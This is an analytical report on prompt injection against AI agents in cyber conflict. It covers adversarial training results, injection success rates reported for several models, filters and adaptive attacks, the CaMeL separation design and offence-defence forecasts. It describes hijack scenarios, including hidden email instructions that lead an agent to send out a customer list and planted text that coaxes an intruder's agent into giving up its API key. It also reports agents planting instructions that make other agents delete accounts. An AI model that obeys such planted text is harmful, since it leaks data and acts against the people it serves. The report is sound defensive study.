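| Model and training | Source of attacks | Successful hijacks (of 40) | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no training | – | – | 62% |
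| Qwen, reinforcement learning | RL-Hammer | 11 | 55% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | PISmith | 19 | 61% |
| Qwen, imitation | RL-Hammer | 6 | 49% |
| Qwen, imitation | PISmith | 5 | 54% |
| Llama, no training | – | – | 40% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | RL-Hammer | 10 | 30% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | PISmith | 11 | 26% |
| Llama, imitation | RL-Hammer | 6 | 15% |
| Llama, imitation | PISmith | 8 | 16% |

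In three of the four comparisons, the agent trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. But even the weakest trained Qwen agent held out on 21 of the 40 tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the researchers chose all 40 because simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen on them. The results therefore do not show that training makes agents less safe.

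The evidence that the larger collection was worse is also fairly weak. Three of the four differences amount to one or two tasks, and one of those favours the larger collection. The fourth, 19 hijacks against 11, would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two results came from separate samples. The agents trained on PISmith's attacks also completed more ordinary tasks in three of the four comparisons, and an agent that is more likely to act may simply be easier to hijack. At the opposite extreme, the Llama agents trained by imitation resisted most attacks but failed at about five ordinary tasks in six.

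He and colleagues think the likely cause is that the automated attackers repeat themselves. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, it gets more reward by reusing the trick on new tasks than by looking for another. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already found that it satisfied its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

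To look for repetition, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack worked, reduced the descriptions to a list of techniques, and scored from 0 to 1 how well the list explained a separate set of attacks. The score should rise as a collection gains new techniques. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 against Qwen and 0.35 against Llama, and PISmith's stalled or fell after an early stage. Because both collections stalled, repetition is a better explanation for why neither produced a strong defence than for why one did worse than the other.

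The PIPETTE system gives the attacker an extra reward for each working attack, equal to 1 minus the share of the attack that known techniques explain. The extra reward is zero if they explain all of it and 0.75 if they explain only a quarter. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, and gives it feedback on individual words instead of a single verdict on the whole task.

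Zorz reports that after this training, standard attacks against the two small models succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that could rewrite their text about 250 times succeeded on at most four of the 40 tasks. The trained Qwen agent completed 63 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 60 before training, so the training had not made it overcautious. PIPETTE changes both the attacks and the training method, so these results alone don't show how much the greater variety of attacks contributed.

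The variety of attacks matters just as much when judging a developer's claims. A company that has trained its model on thousands of successful attacks may have covered hundreds of techniques or only five. *GPT-Red* (2026) lists diversity among the aims for OpenAI's attacker, because an attacker with a single style is less useful for training. Google's automated testing of Gemini 4 rewards new techniques, but *AutoPI* (2026) points out that Google has not published how many it covered. *AutoPI* also notes that researchers have no common list of techniques for comparing attackers or defences.

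### Injection rates for recent models

Developers' figures come from different tests. TechRepublic gives OpenAI's August results for the GPT-5.6 models, and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives a later result for GPT-6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the German IT company ctsd, compares Astra with Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives two other results for Opus 5. Digital Applied (2026) takes its figure for Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The table omits the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

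| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.87% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect attacks through documents and web pages | 8.5% | ctsd |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same comparison as Astra | 4.8% | ctsd |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
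| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | Programming, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |

Opus 5 has three different rates, ranging from 0% to 4.8%, so a model's result in one test is a poor guide to how it will do in another.

An agent's vulnerability to attack can depend more on its task than on its model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. This may be partly because a programming tool usually returns short, predictable output, whereas a screen can show almost anything.

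OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Direct attacks matter less for the contest between security agents, because neither side is normally the user of the other's agent. They are also easier to train against, because a model can safely refuse a hostile user, whereas an email assistant still has to read the message that contains the injection and use the rest of it. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, the failure rate fell by about four-fifths for direct attacks and about a quarter for indirect ones, assuming that OpenAI kept the tests the same.

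Low attack success rates in a developer's own tests may also reflect training on similar attacks. If OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train a model and to test it, the model may have learned to resist GPT-Red's methods in particular. In a separate article on Claude Opus 4.8, VentureBeat made a similar criticism of OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5, which covered one kind of tool and used attacks the company already knew.

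### Filters and attackers who adapt

An input classifier is a separate model that reads incoming text before the agent does and estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the filter blocks the text or removes part of it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more harmless material. Even when the filter correctly detects an attack, discarding the whole email also discards whatever the user needed from it. Zorz says PromptGuard, a widely used detector, has this problem.

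Filters can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 4.8, additional safeguards cut the success rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5%. If the attacks were the same in both conditions, the safeguards stopped about 98% of those that would have worked. But on Opus 4.6's graphical interface, safeguards only lowered the chance of a success within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. The models and tasks differ, so the gap may have several causes. One is probably that even if a filter stops nearly every first attempt, a persistent attacker has 199 more chances to find an attack it misses.

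An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. He et al. distinguish two meanings of the term: an attacker may know how the defence works, or may revise the attack after seeing how the agent responds. A fixed collection of old attacks is adaptive in neither sense, so it mainly tests whether a filter recognises attacks its makers have already seen.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The 12 included trained models as well as filters, so adaptive attacks are a problem for both.

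A more recent case involves a classifier that checks the agent's commands instead of its input. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code's autonomous mode that Anthropic commissioned. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attack. Rehberger's web-page attack on the same mode then worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

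Both results can be accurate. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of all possible attacks, a true success rate above about 4% would be unlikely. The ten repetitions add little evidence, because they test the same attacks again. But the sample was not random, and the scenarios evidently did not cover Rehberger's kind of attack. His attack arranged the circumstances so that the model's own reasonable steps led to the harmful result, without ever telling the model to do anything harmful. A filter designed to detect hostile instructions would have very little to detect.

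PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that an adaptive attacker combining several known techniques succeeded about 1% of the time in one of Anthropic's own tests. An adaptive attacker is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks, but someone like Rehberger can still come up with a new technique.

### Separating untrusted text from permissions

A third repair is built on the assumption that text will sometimes fool the model. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email the warehouse the delivery date from a supplier's latest message. An intruder controls the supplier's mailbox and has hidden an instruction in that message to send the company's customer list to an outside address. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads the message can also open files and send mail, so if the instruction fools it, it will send the list.

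CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), divides the work:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the message, extracts the delivery date and sends the date to the warehouse.
2. Conventional software runs the program and fetches the message, which the planning model never sees.
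3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns a date.
4. The software labels the date as information from the supplier. Before it sends anything, it checks whether the company's rules allow information with that label to go to that recipient.

Even if the hidden instruction fully controls the second model's output, that model cannot open the customer list or send an email, and no step of the program opens or emails the list. The most the model can do is return a false date, so a lorry may arrive on the wrong day.

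The labels matter more when the request leaves out a detail. If the user asks the assistant to send a contract to "the address in the message", the intruder can choose the address. The software has labelled the address as coming from an untrusted source, so a rule can block the email or require the user to confirm it.

On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, or about one-twelfth fewer. Unlike a low attack success rate, CaMeL's protection follows from the structure of the system, so rewriting the planted text 200 times does not help an attacker get a forbidden action past the rules.

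The guarantee depends on the rules and the software that applies them. Someone has to decide in advance which information may go where. If the rules are too strict, the system keeps asking users for confirmation, and they may start giving it out of habit. CaMeL also doesn't check whether information is true, so a false delivery date, or a forged log note that describes an attack as routine maintenance, can pass through it if the plan calls for that information.

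Microsoft has developed a related design called FIDES. According to PYMNTS, it uses information flow control, in which data carries labels and fixed rules use them to determine where it may go. Unlike a model's judgement, these rules produce the same result every time. In Santos-Grueiro's experiment on a security task, a fixed check blocked every unsafe action that the models still proposed after a warning.

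Separation is harder to apply to an open-ended investigation. An analyst tracing a break-in reads one log, finds an unfamiliar address and decides what to look at next. A planning model that may not read the log can't make that decision. The designer could let the reading model return only a fixed set of answers, such as "suspicious" or "normal", but an attacker can still try to change the answer. In Pandey and Bhujang's log tests, one attack still worked a third of the time with the output restricted in this way. The one-in-twelve loss on everyday office tasks therefore probably underestimates the loss in security work.

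### Whether intruders can use the same repairs

Training benefits everyone who runs the trained model, including attackers. When two Claude models refused to give AgentTrap their operator's key, the resistance Anthropic had built in protected the attacking side. An intruder who wants that resistance from a leading commercial model has to get past its guardrails, while a company's security staff can often get approved access. The intruder can avoid the guardrails by using an open-weight model. The models that He and colleagues trained were small enough for a modest budget, so a well-organised criminal group could do the same, though most intruders will probably rely on whatever resistance their chosen model already has.

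This training teaches a model to distrust instructions in what it reads. It should therefore protect an intruder's agent from planted instructions like those Mantis used in 2024. It does much less against false information, because an agent exploring a network has no trusted source for checking which version of a program a server runs or which passwords are real.

Intruders can also run filters, and their private filters are much harder for defenders to study than a company's filter is for criminals. A company's filter is often a commercial product, so criminals can buy it and practise until something gets through. But an intruder's filter has to leave the agent enough information to continue the attack, and the detectors that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tried had difficulty with this.

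Attackers and defenders differ most clearly in how system design can protect them. An intruder has little to protect, mainly the key to the model provider and the machine that runs the agent, and can keep both out of reach of the attack tools, as one of the agents in the AgentTrap test did. This takes little effort and makes a counterstrike much harder. But an intruder's agent learns what to do next from the replies of the system it is attacking, so it can't follow a plan written in advance. A company can write such plans for routine work like processing invoices, but it has far more data and permissions to protect, spread over many agents. Keeping secrets and plans separate from untrusted input can therefore prevent defenders' worst losses, while it can keep intruders from being taken over but not from being misled.

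### An unsolved problem with falling rates

In August 2025 Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI conceded that December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's article on Opus 5. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's March 2026 guidance takes a similar view and advises developers to limit the harm that a successful manipulation can do, because they cannot count on recognising every hostile input.

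The rates have since fallen. On the same Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts dropped from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In June, between the releases of those two models, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result to date on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. An outside firm wrote the tests, so developer bias is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Failure rates can fall even if current models can't be made perfectly safe. Pant and colleagues' proof sets no minimum failure rate, so training could keep lowering the rate without reaching zero. Schneier's statement is about security in the strict sense, and Rehberger's attack on Opus 5 a year later is consistent with it. But for an ordinary email assistant facing recycled attacks, a rate of 2.0% instead of 5.5% is a meaningful improvement in protection.

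The number of successful attacks depends on how many are attempted as well as on the success rate. If companies' agents faced 2.75 times as many attacks of the same quality, the increase would cancel out the whole improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Only those who use the new model benefit from the improvement. A company that built its assistant on an older model keeps that model's weaknesses until it upgrades, and so does an intruder who downloaded an open-weight model last year.

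## Strategic analyses of which side gains

Attackers and defenders can both upgrade their agents or fall behind, so the effect of a shared weakness depends on how else their positions differ. Lohn's survey lists those differences. He reviewed the literature on cyber conflict, talked to several of its prominent authors, and found nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. For each argument, he asked what AI might change, using lists of AI's likely strengths, such as speed and scale, and weaknesses, such as false statements and poor security. He considered several levels of AI ability, from the error-prone assistants of early 2025 to systems better than any human expert.

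Lohn doesn't judge whether the arguments are sound or how much each one matters, so having nine on each side does not mean that the sides are evenly matched. He mentions manipulable AI under only a few of the arguments, but it is relevant to others too. The last column of the table shows how it applies to seven of the 18, sometimes going beyond what he wrote.

| Argument | Favours | What changes if agents are easy to manipulate |
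|---|---|---|
| Defenders determine the digital terrain | Defence | They can plant text where an intruder's agent will read it |
| Defenders can observe their networks | Defence | Intruders can write log entries that mislead the observer |
| Defence can be resilient | Defence | Agents replace staff whom intruders could not control digitally |
| Attackers choose whom to strike | Offence | They can pick companies whose agents they have practised on |
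| Attackers choose when to strike | Offence | They can strike after finding a working injection and before an upgrade |
| Targets are easy to find | Offence | Companies have to read messages from strangers |
| Defence requires reliability | Offence | A hijacked agent can shut down the systems it protects |

Manipulable agents strengthen all four offensive advantages and one of the three defensive ones, and weaken the other two. That fits Lohn's remark that vulnerable AI probably makes defenders' work harder. But this count is no better a guide to which side gains than the count of nine against nine, because planted text could matter more than the other six advantages combined if it reliably stopped intruders' agents.

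One of Lohn's premises looks out of date. He wrote that AI models had historically become easier to manipulate as they became more capable, partly because complex inputs leave more places to hide an attack. But in the Gray Swan competitions, capability made little difference overall, and Anthropic's more capable models were harder to hijack than its smaller ones.

### Three other assessments

Lohn (2025) condensed the survey into a brief for policymakers a month later, *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. He again declined to name a winner, but he thought defenders could gain more than attackers if AI did routine security work reliably and defenders kept up with newly discovered flaws. He was optimistic partly because of layered defences, which force an intruder to get past several barriers. He later warned that these defences may break down against attackers who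 use AI to adapt and work at large scale, in an article summarised in CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025).

Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that AI has helped defenders on balance so far, but that three trends could reverse this. The best models are becoming too expensive to run across a whole network, AI may come to automate attacks from start to finish, and models remain unreliable, which hurts defenders more than attackers. He focuses more on these dangers than on the benefits because a shift towards attackers would be so destabilising, but says the evidence for such a shift isn't necessarily stronger.

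The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of experts published in June, predicts that attackers will have the advantage in the near term. AI can easily shorten the work of finding flaws, writing exploits and deceiving people. Checking alerts and repairing systems are harder to speed up because they require coordination between teams. Later, defenders could benefit from AI that continuously tests and repairs their systems. Paul England, one of the consultation's co-authors, calls the longer-term outlook "cautiously optimistic" in Galvin's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (2026).

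All three assessments discuss vulnerable AI, mostly as a problem for organisations that adopt it. Lohn warns that companies may build vulnerable AI into critical systems to cut costs. Withers describes how attackers could turn automated defences against their owners. The National Academies consider AI as a target as well as a tool, and warn that a manipulation can spread when one automated step triggers another.

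However, their overall forecasts depend mainly on speed, cost and reliability. The National Academies' reasons for expecting attackers to gain first would hold even if nobody could hijack an agent, so that forecast is not evidence that a shared weakness favours attackers.

The experts disagree more clearly about adoption. The National Academies think critical infrastructure without AI defences would face automated attacks on a scale people can't handle. The AI Now Institute sees a potentially existential risk to critical systems if US defence and intelligence agencies adopt such tools without understanding their weaknesses. Both could be right about different jobs, because an agent that replaces easily fooled staff adds less risk than one with powers nobody had before.

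### Who writes what the other side reads

Defenders control most of what an intruder's agent reads on their machines. Lohn expects AI to speed up the creation of decoys, which should make it easier to plant text for the agent to read. Defenders can also see which items the agent opens and what it does next. The National Academies regard defenders' visibility into their own systems as a potential structural advantage, because attackers would find it hard to match.

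Attackers can write to fewer of a company's systems than defenders can, but they can do so earlier. A hostile email can arrive before any break-in, whereas a decoy does nothing until an intruder's agent starts exploring. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, notes that public-facing agents are more exposed to untrusted text. A company can limit what those agents may do or decide not to use them, but an intruder's agent has to read the target's text to make progress, so defenders have the better position in this respect.

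Attackers have better opportunities to practise than defenders do. Lohn observes that human experts might also be easier to trick if an attacker could first test billions of attempts on them or on similar people. Criminals can practise in a similar way on a commercial assistant, but defenders seldom know which agent to practise on.

### Who can change models or drop guardrails

Intruders can usually replace a vulnerable model faster than companies can. Lohn lists bureaucracy among defenders' disadvantages because purchasing rules and security approvals can cause long delays. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* describes these delays as a "window of opportunity" for attackers, since slow and costly compliance procedures leave many organisations behind.

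Companies also have good reason to be careful. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many industries. An intruder, by contrast, often loses only one attempt when a new model malfunctions.

Lohn suggests that organisations reduce the delay by approving whole product lines in advance, so that they can use each new release immediately. A company with such a policy could have moved from Claude Opus 4.8 to the more resistant Opus 5 without a new review. But the same attack often works on several models from one developer, so in an emergency a company may need a model from another developer that it has already approved and tested. Hugging Face found this when refusals delayed its responders.

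Intruders can also avoid guardrails by switching to an open-weight model, though this doesn't protect them from false information. The National Academies expect restrictions on leading models to provide only a temporary delay, because capable open models will continue to spread. Intruders will therefore probably have more models to choose from, including some that are harder to mislead than today's open-weight models.

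Defenders may be able to run larger models than attackers. Lohn argues that, to avoid notice, attackers inside a network may have to use a small model on the victim's machine or exchange little data with a larger one elsewhere. If smaller models are easier to manipulate, this constraint would help defenders. However, many of the agents in the experiments with planted text used large remote models and sent only commands to the target, so the constraint may not affect most attacks.

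### What a hijack costs each side

Withers warns that an automated defence becomes more useful to an attacker as it is given more authority, and compares a hijacked defence to an autoimmune disease. For example, if a hospital's security agent can disconnect any machine that seems infected, an intruder who plants false signs of infection in the logs might get the agent to disconnect the hospital's main servers, without breaking into any of them.

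An intruder whose agent is misled by planted text usually loses time, money and perhaps access to one target. Lohn notes that a failed attack can also reveal the intruder's tools and servers, and defenders can share what they learn. That can be a serious loss for a professional group, but it is likely to be smaller than the loss to a hospital that has to stop treating patients.

Governments that attack other countries have more to fear. Their cyberweapons have sometimes spread further than intended. The most expensive case was in 2017, when the Russian malware NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world and caused more than $10 billion in damage. If planted text diverted a government's AI agent to the wrong network, the government could face retaliation for an attack it had not ordered. Defenders might deter some governments by planting such text, but they would put an uninvolved organisation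 at risk.

Companies can reduce their losses by limiting what an agent may do on its own. In the CSET brief, Lohn recommends delays and human approval for dangerous steps such as deleting or encrypting important files. He also advises keeping manual controls and staff who know how to use them. These measures would contain both hijacked agents and ordinary intruders, but defenders would lose some of the speed they wanted from AI.

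### Legal limits on striking back

Defenders who hijack an intruder's AI agent could do the intruder more harm by using the agent to take over its operator's machine, as Mantis did in the laboratory. This would usually be illegal for private companies. Lohn writes that companies and individuals have very little legitimate scope to use offensive techniques, even in self-defence. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to other people's computers and makes no general exception for victims of an attack. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have allowed some countermeasures, but neither passed.

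A company takes much less legal risk if its planted text only stops an agent or wastes the agent's time on the company's own server. The AgentTrap method, which prompts an agent for its operator's API key, is harder to classify. A company that reported the key to the model provider would take less legal risk than one that used it to look through the operator's account.

Striking back could also harm the wrong people, because intruders often work through machines that belong to someone else. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had broken into its systems. A counterstrike might have hit OpenAI, or another company whose machines the agents were using. Withers adds that if both sides automate their attacks, a conflict could escalate faster than people can calm it down.

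These limits put defenders at a disadvantage, since a criminal who hijacks a company's agent is already breaking the law and has little reason to hold back. Lohn thinks governments might give companies more freedom if AI attacks became much harder to stop by other means. Until then, the most damaging use of planted text against intruders is mainly an option for governments.

### A thousand agents with the same weakness

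Many companies will run far more agents than their attackers do, and each of a company's agents is a possible way in. The effect of having many agents depends on whether their weaknesses are independent or shared. In a made-up example, a company runs 1,000 defensive agents, each with a 5% chance of falling to a particular attack. The agents' outcomes could be independent, or all the agents could have the same weakness and respond identically.

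| | Independent weaknesses | One shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average number hijacked | 50 | 50 |
| Typical result | 37 to 63, about 19 times in 20 | None (95%) or all 1,000 (5%) |
| Chance that at least one falls | Almost 100% | 5% |
| Chance that more than half fall | Almost zero | 5% |

Which version is worse for defenders depends on what the attacker wants. An intruder who needs only one way into a company would prefer independent weaknesses, because the chance of at least one success is

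1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰

which is practically certain. An attacker who wants to disable a whole industry at once needs a shared weakness. The average of 50 conceals this difference, so it is a poor measure of risk for anyone who could survive losing 50 agents but not 1,000.

A shared weakness looks fairly safe against one untested attack, but it is much more dangerous if the attacker can rehearse. The attacker can buy a copy of the agent and test attacks on it in private. If each new attack has a 5% chance of working, the attacker needs 20 attempts on average to find one that does, and can then use it on all 1,000 agents. If the agents' weaknesses were independent, success on the private copy would give no information about the others.

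Real agents fall between the two versions. When the Arena's organisers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again. At that rate, a successful attack would hijack at least 500 of 1,000 identical agents doing the same task, but fewer if their tasks differed. A shared weakness can also be easier to fix, because one update from the provider may protect every agent that installs it.

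The illustration assumes that hijacked agents don't attack one another, but FDD (2026), a public comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reports that some agents already in use have planted instructions for others, in some cases to make them delete their own accounts. If each hijacked agent can pass on the attack, even a weakness that few agents share with the first victim could cause a large outbreak. The problem would then be systemic as well as systematic, in Lohn's terms.

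### One intruder against a thousand companies

The same arithmetic applies to an intruder who uses one model to attack 1,000 companies. Suppose each company plants text that has a 5% chance of stopping the intruder's agent. On average, 50 attacks stop, whether or not the companies use the same text. If they write different texts and the outcomes are independent, the number stopped will be close to 50. If they all buy the same text from one supplier, there is a 5% chance that every attack stops and a 95% chance that none does.

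The consequences are different, though. An intruder who loses 50 of 1,000 attacks may hardly notice. If all 1,000 stop, the intruder will probably investigate the cause, change models and start again. A company can't recover its customers' data so easily after its agents have sent it to a criminal. Even if much better traps stopped four attacks in five, 200 of the 1,000 companies would still suffer a break-in.

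An intruder's reliance on one model gives defenders an opportunity. Lohn lists defenders' greater numbers as one of their advantages because they can share discoveries quickly. If one of 1,000 companies finds text that stops the intruder's agent, it can pass the text to the other 999 before the intruder reaches them. This works best if the companies share the text privately, since the intruder could filter out a published one. The companies also need to recognise the model, or at least try the text soon after someone discovers that it works.

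### Variety and its limits

Reliance on one product is an old concern in computer security. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Daniel Geer, Bruce Schneier and five co-authors argued that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture. Because so many computers ran the same operating system, a single attack could hit most of them at once, much as one disease can ruin a field planted with a single crop. They recommended a greater variety of systems, so that an attack on one would leave others working.

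Lohn suggests that AI could supply some of this variety. Developers can tell a model to vary the code it writes, and defenders can tell it to vary how it sets up each network. Developers can also adjust the randomness of a model's output. It would be much harder to get thousands of human programmers to avoid copying one another.

This suggestion addresses flaws in what AI produces. If the same model designed defences for 1,000 companies, a mistake in one design would be less likely to appear in all the others. It doesn't stop the model itself from following a planted instruction. Greater randomness might make an attack work on some copies and fail on others, but it could also make a defensive agent less consistent at its ordinary work.

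Using several different models tackles the weakness more directly. If the 1,000 agents ran on four models, 250 on each, and the models' weaknesses were independent, the chance of losing every agent to one attack would fall from 5% to

0.05⁴ = 0.00000625

or one in 160,000. The chance of losing at least one group of 250 would rise from 5% to 18.5%. Variety therefore protects a company against total failure while making a partial failure more likely. That is a good exchange for a power grid that can run at reduced capacity, but a bad one for a company whose agents can all open the same secret file.

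Using different models helps less if the same attacks work on them. In the TRAP tests by Korgul and colleagues, 80 of the 630 injections worked on GPT-5, and 71 of those also worked on DeepSeek-R1. A company that used both models instead of only GPT-5 would have reduced the number of injections that could hijack all its agents from 80 to 71. But the number that could hijack at least one agent would have risen from 80 to 282, because DeepSeek-R1 had many weaknesses of its own, so using both models would have added far more risk than it removed.

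A mixture of models works better if they are about equally resistant and share few weaknesses. Models from different developers may still share many. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that it took fewer attacks to break a group of models after they had all trained on outputs from the same teacher model. If developers continue to learn from one another's models, a company could buy from four suppliers and get much less protection than the calculation suggests.

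Adding a different kind of check offers protection that adding another language model may not. Withers recommends using a range of techniques to detect and stop attacks, and dividing responsibilities among different tools and people. Fixed rules enforced by conventional software, as in CaMeL, would still apply even if a prompt injection fooled every model on the market.
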